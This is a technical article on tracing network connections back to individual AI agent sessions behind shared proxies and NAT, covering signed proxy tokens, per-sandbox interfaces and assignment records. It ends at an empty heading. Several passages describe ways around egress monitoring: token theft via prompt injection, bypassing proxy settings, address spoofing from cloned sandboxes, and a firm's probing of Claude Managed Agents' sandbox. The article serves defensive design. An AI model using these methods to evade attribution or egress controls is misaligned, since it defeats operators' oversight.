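# Attributing network flows to individual agent sessions behind shared egress and NAT

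## What happens to a session's identity between sandbox and internet

On a platform that runs AI agents, network attribution means finding out which agent opened a connection and whom it was working for. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as running a command, fetching a page or installing a library. Companies run hundreds of these agents, often with all their traffic reaching the internet from one public address. Someone who finds that address in a log can usually identify the company, but can't tell its agents apart from the address alone.

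A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on behalf of a user, with its own start, end and identifier. A *task* is a piece of work the session has to do; one session may handle several tasks, and one task may spread over several sessions. The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine. In some early designs, the session and the sandbox were nearly the same thing. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in an engineering post that it first put every part of its hosted agents into a single container. It later split them into a session (a log of everything that happened), a sandbox, and a loop that calls the model and routes its commands, so that it could replace one part without disturbing the others. After such a split, somebody has to record which session used which sandbox, and when.

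Platforms share addresses because many corporate firewalls admit only traffic from listed addresses, so customers want their agents' traffic to come from a fixed one. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* describes the usual arrangement, in which a gateway replaces each sandbox's private address with one public address that the customer's firewall allows. E2B, another sandbox vendor, has no fixed addresses, but it lets customers route sandbox connections through their own proxy and lists a stable source address as the first reason to do so. Sharing is still a design choice, since *Nexus* (2026), a system for connecting agents across clouds and devices, can bind an agent to its own public IPv6 address where address allocation permits.

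In a hypothetical fleet, 400 sandboxes share the address 203.0.113.10. Each sandbox opens one connection every two seconds, including one every 20 seconds to the same package registry, a public server from which programmers download libraries. Together the sandboxes open 200 connections a second, about 17 million a day, and the registry receives 20 a second from what looks like a single client.

### One request, hop by hop

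Suppose an agent in one of the 400 sandboxes installs a library from the registry. The route below borrows from two real designs. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* explains the production setup at the AI company V7, and Tensorlake's *Updating egress policies on running sandboxes* covers the host side of a commercial sandbox service. The addresses and ports are made up.

| Recording point | Source address and port | What the source address identifies |
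|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | 192.168.0.2:41822 | Nothing outside this sandbox |
| Host, at the sandbox's network interface | 10.20.0.57:41822 | The sandbox |
| Egress proxy, incoming side | 10.20.0.57:41822 | The sandbox |
| Egress proxy, outgoing side | 10.30.0.5:52310 | The proxy |
| NAT gateway, after rewriting | 203.0.113.10:61044 | The platform |
| Package registry | 203.0.113.10:61044 | The platform |

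The first loss of identity happens before any packet leaves the sandbox. When a process (a running program, here the installer) asks the operating system for a connection, the operating system picks a source port, a number that distinguishes the machine's connections. The source address, source port, destination address, destination port and protocol make up the *five-tuple*, which identifies a *flow*, the packets of one connection. A log summarises each flow as one record. An example record in the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contains two addresses, source port 34892, destination port 22, protocol number 6 (TCP), a count of 54 packets and 8,855 bytes, start and end times, and the network interface and the account it belongs to. It has no field for the program that opened the connection or the task behind it. The operating system had a table linking the connection to its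 process, but the packets do not carry that information.

Flows become temporarily easier to attribute at the host. Every sandbox on the machine might well use the same internal address, such as 192.168.0.2. On Tensorlake's hosts, each sandbox's traffic passes through its own virtual network interface. If the sandbox is a small virtual machine, the host also translates its internal address to one the host has chosen, such as 10.20.0.57, which belongs to only one sandbox at a time.

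The next stage is the *egress proxy*, a server that makes outbound connections on behalf of sandboxes and can log and filter them. Its log misses any traffic that bypasses the proxy. Programs can ignore the usual proxy environment variables, and simedw shows a few lines of Python that do so and connect directly. V7 therefore gives every agent run its own virtual switch, with firewall rules that allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port. The rules also drop the sandbox's DNS lookups, the queries that turn host names into addresses, so the proxy has to make them instead.

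For an encrypted web connection, the installer sends the proxy a *CONNECT* request, which asks it to open a tunnel to a named host. According to MDN's *CONNECT request method*, the request target contains only a host name and port. The proxy opens a second connection from its own address, so the sandbox's address does not reach the destination. Once the tunnel is open, the proxy forwards data blindly in both directions. (With unencrypted HTTP, the proxy receives the whole request.) The proxy does not forward anything the client sent only to it, such as the signed token that identifies the run in V7's design.

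Web engineers faced this problem long before there were agents. *Forwarded HTTP Extension* (Petersson and Nilsson, 2014) says that losing client information at a proxy hampers diagnostics, access control and abuse handling, and it defines a header that a proxy can use to pass on the client's address. The header is optional, and the document recommends leaving it off by default because the data is sensitive. It would not help much here anyway, because the request inside a CONNECT tunnel is encrypted and a proxy that only forwards the bytes cannot add a header to it.

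The last step is *network address translation* (NAT), which rewrites a connection's inside address and port to a shared outside address and port. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives an example in which a machine at 10.0.0.10 sends a packet from port 3017, and the translator changes the pair to 138.76.28.4, port 1024, before the packet goes out. The translator must store this port mapping to reverse the change on replies. Srisuresh and Egevang acknowledge that NAT takes away the "end-to-end significance of an IP address" and makes up for it with extra state in the network. The port mapping is the direct link between the last inside address and the public one, and it can disappear soon after the connection closes unless the operator logs it.

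In the example request, the NAT gateway replaces only the proxy's address, because the proxy had already replaced the sandbox's. On a platform without a proxy, the gateway would replace the sandbox's address, 10.20.0.57. An investigator has to know which layout was in use to tell whether the proxy's log or the gateway's log contains the sandbox's address.

The literature on NAT uses the word "session" for something much smaller than an agent's run. In *IP Network Address Translator (NAT) Terminology and Considerations*, Srisuresh and Holdrege (1999) define a session as the traffic that a translator manages as one unit, which for TCP is identified by a pair of addresses and a pair of ports. They caution that an application may treat many of these as a single session. This applies to agent sessions, since an hour-long one in the invented fleet opens about 1,800 connections.

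### The chain from user to request

Full attribution links a user to a session, the session to a sandbox, the sandbox to a process, the process to a connection, and the connection to a request. Each link needs its own record, and those records come from different systems.

The platform's account database links each user to a session, and the scheduler that assigns sandboxes links each session to a sandbox. The scheduler's records need times as well as names because platforms reuse components such as proxies and addresses. An address that belongs to one customer's session at noon may belong to another's at one o'clock. At V7, the proxy keeps running while sandboxes come and go, and the platform loads a run's details into the proxy when the run claims a sandbox.

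The link between a process and its connection is lost unless something on or near the machine records it. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* claims that the company's OpenShell sandbox logs the destination host, the port, the calling binary and the decision to allow or deny for every connection. This is a vendor's description of its own product. Even with these fields, the log may not identify the exact process, because a binary is a program file that two processes can run at once.

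Identifying the individual requests within a connection is a separate step. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts the system calls a program makes to its operating system. At that level, a download from a registry and a theft of data look the same because both are connections to some address on port 443. The system therefore forces traffic through a proxy that inspects each request's method, URL and body. V7's proxy can also read requests because it decrypts traffic and re-encrypts it before sending it to the destination. Tensorlake chose not to decrypt traffic, partly to avoid reading its customers' traffic, so its proxy only checks the opening bytes of a connection for a host name. An operator with V7's design could report which file a session downloaded, while Tensorlake could report only that the session contacted the registry.

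An operator can be sure of one link in the attribution chain and have no evidence for the next, most clearly when a session uses sub-agents. In Anthropic's hosted service, an agent can delegate work to other agents within its session, and Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* specifies that they all share the same sandbox, filesystem and stored credentials. Each has a separate thread with its own history, and a session can have up to 25 such child threads at a time, not counting those that belong to larger automated workflows. If two sub-agents run the same download command in the same second, the operator can use the host's record to identify the sandbox with certainty, and from there the session and the user. The network data can't distinguish the two sub-agents, because they share an address, credentials and a program. The threads' histories might distinguish them if the commands differed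 in some detail. Even with a decrypting proxy, the operator could know the full URL and the user but not which sub-agent made the request.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that an IP address, device identity or service endpoint cannot by itself represent an agent, because the useful questions are which agent is acting, on whose behalf, under what authority and for which task. It calls for future networks to carry some of those answers explicitly. On today's networks, the operator has to reconstruct them from logs.

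### The operator and the destination

The difficulty of the reconstruction depends heavily on who attempts it. The platform's operator has, or could have kept, the internal records (sandbox assignments, proxy logs and port mappings). With these records, it can start from a session and list what it contacted, or start from a connection and trace it back to a session.

The destination's administrators have the source address 203.0.113.10, a time and perhaps a port. The encrypted connection ends at their server, so they can also read the full request, while an operator without decryption has only a host name. A complaint from the registry may therefore include the exact file and account involved but nothing that identifies the session.

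Often the complaint lacks the port as well. According to an Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, servers commonly log the connection time and source address, which isn't enough when hundreds or thousands of machines may have been sharing that address at the same moment. An investigator also needs the source port, the exact time, and records from at least two parties. In the invented fleet, a complaint with the address and the right second matches about 20 connections to the registry, nearly all from different sandboxes if the agents act independently. That is far fewer than 400 candidates, but it doesn't identify the session. An outsider may not know which company to ask. In the protocol from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the investigator asks each participating vendor to search its logs for a narrow window of time.

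### Presented, observed and inferred identity

Evidence that ties a connection to a session can come about in three ways, and they fail differently.

A client can *present* an identity by sending something that names its session. V7 uses a short-lived token, sent with every CONNECT or plain HTTP request, that identifies the customer running the agent and specifies what the run may do. The agent can read its own token, as simedw acknowledges. The proxy therefore establishes only that the sender had the token, and anything that copies the token can pass for the session.

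The infrastructure can *observe* an identity from where traffic enters, regardless of what the client sends. Tensorlake calls the sandbox's source address "the identity every rule keys on" and stresses that the platform, not the guest, assigns it. Code in one sandbox cannot give that address to code in another, as it could a token. However, everything behind one interface has the same identity, including sub-agents, and the address identifies the right session only if the assignment records are correct.

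A proxy can identify a session by both the token it presents and the address where its connection arrives. V7's proxy, for example, listens on a different address for each sandbox's virtual switch. An operator who logs both the token and the address can compare them and investigate any token that arrives at the wrong address. Workload identity also combines a presented credential with the platform's own observation. The program presents a short-lived cryptographic certificate, which the platform issues after checking where and how the program runs.

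If neither kind of record exists, an analyst can *infer* an identity, though not with certainty, from features of the traffic such as its timing or client fingerprints. These fingerprints, such as JA3 and JA4, are short codes computed from the opening message of an encrypted connection.

One recent design uses all three. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) proposes a way for networks to recognise agent traffic and catch impostors. Flows carry a mark used to claim agent status. A gateway that can follow the agent's session sends the verifier a record about each marked flow, including the number of steps in the agent's chain of tool calls. The verifier also takes four measurements from the traffic: duration, throughput, the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received, and how evenly the packets are spaced. If the gateway's record is missing, the verifier relies on these measurements alone.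 In the experiments, the simulator passed the step count directly to the classifier without using the channel for gateway records, so the observed part of the design is close to untested. The inferred part only has to decide whether a flow comes from an agent, which is much easier than using packet timings to pick one session out of 400 that run the same software.

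## Proxy credentials issued to each sandbox

A platform can give each sandbox a *proxy credential*, a secret or signed token that identifies its session to the egress proxy. The proxy rejects connections that arrive without one. For the others, it logs the session's identifier with the destination, which removes much of the need to reconstruct the link later from addresses and times.

### Making the token

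The process starts in the orchestrator, the program that creates sessions and assigns sandboxes to them. When a user starts a session, the orchestrator picks an identifier, writes it into a small record with an expiry time, and signs the record with a private key that never enters the sandbox. V7 and Anthropic both use a *JSON Web Token* (JWT) for this, a format whose standard is the IETF's *RFC 7519*. A JWT consists of three pieces of text joined by dots:

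- The header gives the signature algorithm and often an identifier for the signing key.
- The payload contains the *claims*, which are named facts such as who issued the token and when it expires.
- The signature is a value that the orchestrator computes from the header, the payload and its private key.

Anyone who holds a token can read it, because the header and payload are encoded but not encrypted. Forging one is much harder, because if code in the sandbox changes even one character of the session identifier, the signature no longer matches, and the proxy can detect this with the orchestrator's public key.

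In the invented fleet, the payload for one session might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "fleet-orchestrator",
  "aud": "egress-proxy",
  "sub": "session:s-4127",
  "customer": "acme",
  "sandbox": "10.20.0.57",
  "iat": 1791201600,
  "exp": 1791205200,
  "jti": "t-90c1"
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience (the service that should accept the token), `sub` the subject, and `jti` an identifier for the token itself. `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. In this token they are noon and one o'clock UTC on 5 October 2026. The standard defines those six names, and the platform adds `customer` and `sandbox`.

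The orchestrator must then pass the token to every program that might open a connection. It usually puts the token in the password field of the proxy's address and stores that address in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. simedw gives V7's address as `http://x:<jwt>@proxy:8080`, where `x` is a dummy user name. Most HTTP libraries read the proxy address from variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, so the agent's code needs no changes.

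### From the sandbox to the proxy

A client that finds a user name and password in the proxy's address sends them to the proxy in the `Proxy-Authorization` header. Under the Basic scheme, the client joins the two with a colon and encodes the result in Base64. Decoding recovers both, as the example in http.dev's *Proxy-Authorization* shows, so anyone who can capture traffic on an unencrypted link between the sandbox and the proxy can read the credentials.

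The header can also carry a token directly, under the Bearer scheme. Permit, which sells access-control software for agents, supports this in its egress proxy. However, *Connecting Agents*, a page of its documentation, warns that the proxy variables Permit exports do not authenticate anything by themselves. The client has to read the token from a file and add the header to each request, or the proxy returns error 407 (Proxy Authentication Required). Permit also has a launcher that avoids this problem by embedding the token in the proxy's address, as V7 does.

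Each plain HTTP request is independent, so the client sends the token in a `Proxy-Authorization` header every time, and the proxy checks it. With HTTPS, the client sends the header once, on the CONNECT request that opens the tunnel, because the proxy can't read the encrypted traffic that follows. A client that put the token in a request inside the tunnel would send it to the destination.

One check therefore covers everything in the tunnel, which may be a single download or hundreds of requests over several hours. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can log each request separately, but it has to store the session from the CONNECT because the requests inside don't repeat the token. A tunnel can also stay open after its token becomes invalid. Permit's *Security* page states that the proxy does not re-check traffic inside an open tunnel that it isn't decrypting. After a revocation, that traffic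 continues until the client closes the tunnel or an idle timeout ends it, so the log should record when each tunnel opened and closed.

Some networks chain proxies together. *p7*, a thread on the HTTP working group's mailing list, quotes draft wording under which the first proxy that asked for the credentials consumes them. A second proxy further out would receive the connection from the first proxy, without the session token.

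The proxy should check more than a token's signature before accepting it. Anthropic's *Verify session identity in self-hosted environments* covers a different token, which sessions present to a customer's internal services, but most of its checklist would also suit an egress proxy. The service should require the expected signature algorithm, issuer, audience and role, and reject expired tokens. The role matters because Anthropic signs several kinds of token with the same set of keys, and only one kind is a session token.

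A verifier with the public key can do all of this without contacting the orchestrator, but then it can't learn that a session has ended. Anthropic says that its session tokens stay valid until they expire, regardless of what happens to the session, and that it publishes no feed of revoked tokens. V7's proxy instead calls back to the orchestrator to verify the token, so V7 should be able to cut off a run immediately. In the invented fleet, a callback for every connection would mean about 200 callbacks a second. *Standalone Agent Proxy*, a proxy manual from the secret-storage company Infisical, describes a compromise in which the proxy keeps each active agent's permissions in memory and refreshes them every 60 seconds.

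### Two tokens in use

In June 2026, simedw described how V7's proxy uses the rights in each run's token to decide which domains and models to allow. The token also identifies the customer, but simedw does not mention a session identifier. Since every run gets its own token, V7 could still trace a token to its run if the orchestrator recorded which run received it.

The other example comes from outsiders. Pluto Security (2026), a security firm, opened sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, during its public beta in April 2026 and ran reconnaissance commands inside the sandbox. Ten environment variables contained the proxy's address, with the container's identifier as the user name and a JWT as the password. Pluto decoded the token and found these claims, among others:

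| Claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| `iss` | `anthropic-egress-control` |
| `organization_uuid` | The customer's organisation |
| `session_id` | The session |
| `container_id` | The sandbox |
| `allowed_hosts` | Seven host names |
| `iat` | 1775915748 |
| `exp` | 1775930148 |

The times are 14,400 seconds apart, which is exactly four hours, from 13:55:48 to 17:55:48 UTC on 11 April 2026.

Pluto had allowed the session only one host, `api.github.com`. The platform had added the other six, including `sentry.io`, probably for error reporting. This slightly complicates attribution, because a connection to one of those six hosts under this session's token might come from the platform's own software and be unrelated to the agent's activity.

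These findings describe a beta product from the outside, and Anthropic may have changed it since. Pluto saw only the token, not the proxy's log. Anthropic could use the session identifier in the token to log every connection by session, and that may well be its purpose, but the token alone can't confirm it.

### What a log entry proves

In the invented fleet, the proxy might record the library download from earlier as follows (one entry, spread over several lines):

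```
opened=2026-10-05T12:14:07.412Z closed=2026-10-05T12:14:09.020Z
session=s-4127 token=t-90c1 client=10.20.0.57:41822
method=CONNECT target=registry.example:443 decision=allow
upstream=10.30.0.5:52310
```

The proxy copied `session` and `token` from the signed payload, so the client can't have made them up. The entry proves that a program holding session s-4127's token asked for a tunnel to the registry at 12:14:07, and that the proxy opened one. The orchestrator's records connect the session to a user. The `upstream` field gives the proxy's outgoing address and port, which help match the entry with later records unless the proxy reuses outgoing connections for several clients.

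An install script hidden in a library can contact its author's server, and the proxy will log that connection just as it would one made by a command the model wrote. The log entry therefore attributes the connection to the correct session but doesn't prove that the model chose to make it.

Logging the token's identifier (`jti`) is safer than logging the token itself, since anyone who could read a complete token in the log could use it until it expired. Anthropic recommends recording both the session identifier and the `jti`. Anthropic's sessions receive new tokens as old ones near expiry, so one session can present several. If someone copies a token, the `jti` shows which one, which narrows down when it was copied. Investigators should also compare the log entry's time with the session's recorded end, since a new connection after that point suggests a leftover process or a copied token.

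How precisely an operator can trace a log entry depends on what the token identifies. Permit's records identify an agent by its client ID, so to find the person behind a request, the operator has to match that ID against the consents people have given. Infisical's tokens belong to a *machine identity*, an account for software that an administrator sets up in advance. If several sessions run under the same machine identity, the operator can't tell them apart from a log that contains only the identity.

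A missing log entry doesn't prove that a session made no connection. Permit's proxy logs on a best-effort basis and can drop events when the logging system falls behind, and the company advises customers not to treat the log as a complete compliance record. Permit also counts failed authentications without logging them for each customer, because the proxy can't know whose request it has received until it verifies the token. An expired token with a valid signature would still identify its session, though, so an operator might want to log those refusals, which could easily include attempts to use a stolen token.

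A refused request may appear only in the proxy's log. According to *HTTP Egress Proxy*, Permit's proxy authenticates the client first and does not look up or connect to the destination until a rule allows the request, so neither the NAT gateway nor the destination would have a record of a refused request.

### Copied tokens and bypassed proxies

A token can leave its sandbox in several ways, and a copy works as well as the original. Instructions hidden in a web page might cause the agent to print its environment variables, or the agent might save them to a file that another sandbox later reads. If code in sandbox B then presents sandbox A's token, the signature is valid and the proxy logs the request under session A.

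Infisical argues that a leaked token does limited damage because it can't fetch any secrets and can only route traffic through services that the agent could already reach. That may limit the risk to secrets, but someone with the token can still route traffic under another session's name, so the traffic would be attributed to the wrong session.

One remedy is to shorten the token's lifetime. A four-hour token copied at a random moment works for another two hours on average, while a ten-minute token works for another five minutes. However, a program keeps the environment variables it had when it started. Anthropic refreshes session tokens before they expire, but only programs that Claude starts after a refresh inherit the new value. With ten-minute tokens in environment variables, an hour-long build that keeps opening new connections would start to fail after ten minutes unless it could fetch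 a fresh token another way.

In Permit's system, a token issued before a revocation normally works until it expires. The company's documentation page *Authorization & Trust* describes an option that also denies tokens already in use, for cases such as a lost device or a compromised agent.

A stronger remedy is for the proxy to refuse any token sent from a sandbox other than the one it was issued to. In the hypothetical fleet, the proxy would compare the connection's source address with the token's `sandbox` claim, so a copy of s-4127's token would work only from 10.20.0.57. The log entry would then prove that the holder of the token made the request from the session's own sandbox.

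Pluto presented one container's token from another container in Claude Managed Agents, and the proxy returned error 403 (forbidden). The token's `enforce_container_binding` claim was `false`, so Pluto concluded that the proxy applies a check of its own, likely by matching the source address or network identity. This explanation is a guess, because the 403 shows that the copied token failed but not what the proxy compared. Pluto also noticed that the proxy's address varied between containers, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

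Proxy credentials don't help attribute traffic from programs that ignore the proxy settings, because those programs never present a token. According to Infisical's manual, nothing in its setup forces such programs through the proxy.

V7's firewall rules leave the proxy as the only exit and log the packets they drop for going to any other destination. Each run has its own set of rules, so a failed bypass could provide evidence about that run. V7 also disables IPv6 on each sandbox's virtual switch, since IPv4 firewall rules do not apply to it. In Claude Managed Agents, Pluto removed the proxy variables and found that the sandbox could no longer look up host names and that direct connections to public addresses timed out. On every route Pluto tried, traffic either went through the proxy or failed to get out.

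### Several programs with one token

Source checks and firewalls can't separate programs inside one sandbox. Child processes inherit their parent's environment variables, including the proxy address and the token in it. Anthropic states that its session token doesn't prove which process presented it. Any code that Claude runs can use the token, and so can any MCP server (a helper program that gives the model extra tools) that the session starts.

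Sub-agents have the same problem when they share a sandbox. The operator could issue each one its own token, with a claim for the sub-agent as well as the session. The `act` claim in Anthropic's session token might serve as a model. It is a nested chain that starts with the user who created the session, followed by the runner that started it and the runner's environment. A sub-agent's token could add another link. The platform would then have to set a different proxy address in the environment variables for each sub-agent's commands.

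This would distinguish sub-agents that use only their own tokens, but it would not stop one from using another's token, because on Linux a process can usually read the environment variables of other processes that belong to the same user. In the sandbox Pluto examined, the commands ran as root. An operator who needs reliable attribution for each sub-agent would have to give each one its own sandbox, or at least its own unprivileged user account.

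### Agents that name themselves

A platform can also let agents identify themselves without cryptography. Oktsec's *Per-Agent Egress Control* describes a proxy that reads an agent's name from a header the agent sends, such as `X-Oktsec-Agent: researcher`. The proxy applies that agent's rules and removes the header before forwarding the request. If a request has no such header, the proxy applies the global rules.

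The name isn't secret or signed, so any program that can reach the proxy can use any name. In Oktsec, an agent can reach the domains on its own list as well as those on the global list, so a program that uses another agent's name also gains access to that agent's domains. A program could also leave out the header to avoid a rate limit. In the example configuration, `researcher` is limited to 100 requests a minute, and an anonymous request would not count towards that limit.

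Oktsec's example is a plain HTTP request. With HTTPS, a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic could read the name only if the client included it in the CONNECT request.

A log entry with a self-declared name proves only that the client sent that name. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which of her own agents is stuck in a loop. A signed token could also identify the session while a self-declared name in the header gives the sub-agent, provided the log keeps verified and unverified fields separate.

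### The key that the destination sees

Many requests also need a credential for the destination, such as an API key for a model provider. This credential is easy to confuse with the proxy credential because the egress proxy often handles both. V7 keeps the real keys out of the sandbox. The agent has only a placeholder, which stops software libraries from crashing for lack of a key, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to do this.

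| | Proxy credential | Upstream API key |
|---|---|---|
| Usual header | `Proxy-Authorization` | `Authorization` or `x-api-key` |
| Who checks it | The egress proxy | The destination |
| In the sandbox | The token itself | A placeholder |
| What it identifies | The session | An account at the destination |

If the proxy injects the same key for every sandbox, the destination's log shows all their requests under one account. In the invented fleet, requests from all 400 sandboxes would arrive from 203.0.113.10 with the same key, so the destination could not separate them by address or account. The proxy's own log still contains the session, so the operator can trace requests that the destination can't. V7's proxy also reads usage figures from model providers' responses for billing. If V7's customers shared a key, a provider's account records could not break down usage by customer.

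This problem arises because sandboxes share a credential, and a proxy can avoid it by injecting a different one for each sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) has sample code for a proxy that adds the same stored secret to every sandbox's requests, and for one that looks up a key by the identifier of the container that made the request. LangChain's LangSmith platform, which offers sandboxes, lets a customer run a service that supplies the headers to inject. The proxy sends that service the identity of the sandbox and usually of the user who created it, so the service can issue credentials for each sandbox or each user. The user's identity is missing if someone created the sandbox with a workspace or service key.

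If the platform issues separate keys and records which session used each one, a complaint from the destination that identifies the key lets the operator find the session without a source port or a NAT record. This works only if the destination logs individual keys. If it logs only the account, the complaint can't show which of the account's keys was used.

A proxy token does not always identify the sandbox that uses it. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a setup for the company's Hermes agent in which sandboxes hold proxy tokens instead of real API keys. The setup program creates one token for each provider key, not one for each session, and different sandboxes receive the same tokens. The client sends the token to the destination in the usual `Authorization` header, and the proxy decrypts the request and replaces the token with the corresponding real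 key. The documentation says that the log entry for a refused request includes the source sandbox, but the proxy must get that from something other than the token, presumably the address of the connection.

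## Identity from the network attachment and from workload certificates

If a host gives every sandbox its own network connection, it can tell which sandbox sent a packet by the connection it arrived on. Unlike a proxy credential, this method needs no secret that code inside the sandbox could copy or leave out.

### Interfaces and listeners

V7's proxy listens on a different gateway address for each run's virtual switch, or *bridge*, and simedw notes that a single process can serve them all. Programs in the sandbox connect to `proxy:8080`, a name that the sandbox's hosts file maps to an address. When the proxy accepts a connection, the operating system provides the local address on which it arrived. That address belongs to only one bridge, so it identifies the sandbox even if every sandbox uses the same source address.

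This fails if one sandbox can reach another's gateway address. By default, Linux accepts a packet for any of the host's addresses, regardless of which interface it arrives on. Sandbox A could then connect to sandbox B's gateway address, and a proxy that checked only the connection's local address would log the request under B. V7's firewall drops traffic from a sandbox to the host except on the proxy's port. To prevent this, the rule would also have to check the gateway address, and simedw doesn't mention whether it does.

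In an older, experimental version of Docker's agent sandboxes, described in Docker's *Network policies*, each sandbox had its own proxy on a separate host port, although programs in every sandbox reached their proxy at the same address, `host.docker.internal:3128`. In the current version, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each sandbox is a small virtual machine with an isolated network, and all its outgoing TCP traffic passes through a proxy on the host. Programs that follow the proxy settings use a forward proxy, and a transparent proxy intercepts the rest. The sample log in Docker's *Monitoring policies* shows the sandbox's name beside both kinds of request. Traffic from a program that ignores its proxy settings is therefore still attributed to its sandbox, which wouldn't happen on a platform that relied on tokens alone.

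However, some of an agent's helpers may run outside the sandbox's virtual machine. For example, when a user registers a local MCP server through Docker's gateway, the server runs on the host. Its connections don't pass through the sandbox's network, so the network attachment can't link them to the sandbox.

Cloudflare passes the sandbox's identity in software. A customer writes an outbound handler, a small program that runs on the same machine as the sandbox and receives its web requests. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) shows that the handler also receives `ctx.containerId`, the identifier of the container that made the request. The container presents no credential to the handler because the platform controls the route between them. To read HTTPS requests, Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which the sandbox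 trusts by default. If the platform connected a sandbox to the wrong interceptor, the client would probably reject the certificate, causing an error instead of a false log entry.

A container identifier can cover more than one session. Cloudflare's sample code looks up a sandbox by the user's ID, so if a user ran three sessions in a day on a platform built this way, all three would probably have the same identifier. The operator would need their start and end times to tell them apart.

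The operator also has to record the session's identity in the log. The development tool devsandbox can create a separate Docker network for each session, but it stores logs by project, and the log entry documented in its *Proxy Mode* has no session field. Two sessions on the same project would have separate networks, but their shared log would not show which session each entry came from.

### Recycled and duplicate addresses

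Platforms reuse sandboxes' inside addresses, so logging the address alone is not enough to identify a session. SmolVM, a tool for running virtual machines, takes addresses such as 172.16.0.2 from a pool and returns them when it destroys the machines. In the invented fleet, if every session lasts an hour and a new one follows immediately, each of the 400 inside addresses serves 24 sessions a day, and a log entry with only an address and a date would match all of them.

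Several sandboxes can also have the same inside address at the same time. To start virtual machines quickly, many platforms clone them from a *snapshot* of one that is already running. The snapshot contains the machine's memory, including its network configuration, so every clone starts with the same address. PandaStack's *Networking* explains that the platform accepts this because getting a new address would take time, and its sandboxes are meant to start in 240 milliseconds. Hyper, a similar system, gives every virtual machine the address 172.30.0.2 and relies on the host to tell them apart.

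Firecracker's *Network Connectivity for Clones* explains how a host can do this. Firecracker is the software that runs the small virtual machines behind many agent sandboxes. In the guide's example, every clone has the inside address 192.168.241.2, and the operator does the following for each one:

1. Create a *network namespace*, a separate copy of the host's networking with its own interfaces and rules. Clones in different namespaces can use the same interface name and address without a conflict.
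2. Connect the namespace to the host with a pair of virtual interfaces. Anything that enters one end comes out of the other.
3. Choose a *clone address* that no other virtual machine on the host has.
4. Add a rule that replaces 192.168.241.2 with the clone address as packets leave the namespace, and another that reverses the change on replies.

With the guide's numbering, the first clone and the fifty-eighth would look like this:

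| | Clone 0 | Clone 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Address inside the virtual machine | 192.168.241.2 | 192.168.241.2 |
| Namespace | fc0 | fc57 |
| Interface on the host | veth1 | veth58 |
| Clone address | 192.168.0.3 | 192.168.1.219 |

A log from inside the virtual machine contains only the first of these, so it can't distinguish the clones unless the log collector adds the machine's name. The host has the other three. Newer versions of Firecracker can attach a clone to a host interface with a different name, which removes one reason for using namespaces, but the clone still starts with the address from the snapshot.

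The extra translation slows traffic only slightly. In Firecracker's test with 1,000 active virtual machines on one server, average delay rose from 0.305 to 0.318 milliseconds, and average throughput fell from about 440 to 430 megabits per second per machine.

A clone address is also weaker evidence than an interface of which clone sent a packet. The rule in step 4 changes only packets whose source is 192.168.241.2, so someone with root access inside clone 57 could send a packet with clone 0's address, 192.168.0.3, and it could reach the host with that address unchanged. Replies would go to clone 0, so the forger couldn't normally complete a TCP connection, but a log of individual packets could lead an operator to attribute the packet to the wrong sandbox. The guide's rules don't prevent this, but Linux can with reverse-path filtering, which drops a packet if a reply to its source address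 would leave through a different interface from the one it arrived on. An operator can also log the interface, which code in the virtual machine can't change.

### The assignment record

The scheduler's assignment record can link an interface to a session if it includes both. For the address in the earlier examples, the record might contain these rows:

| Host | Interface | Address | Sandbox | Session | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) |
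|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-03 | veth58 | 10.20.0.57 | sb-8101 | s-4090 | 11:04:12 | 11:58:31 |
| h-03 | veth58 | 10.20.0.57 | sb-8164 | s-4127 | 12:00:00 | 12:47:05 |
| h-03 | veth58 | 10.20.0.57 | sb-8230 | s-4171 | 12:47:40 | |

The proxy logged a connection from 10.20.0.57 at 12:14:07, so it came from session s-4127. The host column matters because another machine can also have an interface called veth58.

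The record is least reliable near the start and end of each session. Only 35 seconds separate the last two sessions, so if the host's clock and the proxy's clock differed by a minute, the operator could attribute the first connections of s-4171 to s-4127. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving an address unused for a few minutes after each session. The orchestrator should write the start time before it lets any traffic through, and the end time only after it closes the remaining connections. Otherwise, some traffic won't match any row.

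Namespaces can also outlive sessions. simedw describes a problem with recycling them between runs. gVisor, the software that isolates the sandbox, removes the address from the namespace's interface when it starts, so the platform has to restore the address after each release. When namespaces are recycled this way, a namespace or address identifies a run only when combined with a time.

Docker's *Audit record reference* lists a `sandbox_id`, which stays the same when a sandbox restarts, and an `audit_session_id`, which identifies one run of the background program that manages the sandboxes. An investigator could easily mistake the `audit_session_id` for the ID of an agent session. One run of the program can manage several sandboxes, so grouping connections by this field could combine the work of unrelated agents. The record also contains the user name, the destination and, when Docker knows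 it, the agent, such as `claude`. The sample network record has no source port, so matching it with a proxy or NAT log would depend on the time and destination.

Another sample, which records a user's approval of a request, has no `sandbox_id`. For network approvals, the investigator can find the earlier record of the blocked request because both records have the same `approval_request_id`. A connection may have gone ahead even if its record shows a denial. One sample record has the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` but the enforcement mode `audit`, in which Docker records its decision without enforcing it.

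According to Docker's *Audit logs*, these records exist only for signed-in users who have a particular licence and whose organisation enforces a policy. Other users still have the command-line log, which groups requests by sandbox and host. Its sample output lists 18 requests to a package registry but gives a time only for the last, 10:15:20. The log can confirm that a sandbox contacted the registry but often can't tie that contact to a particular complaint.

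### From the sandbox to the process

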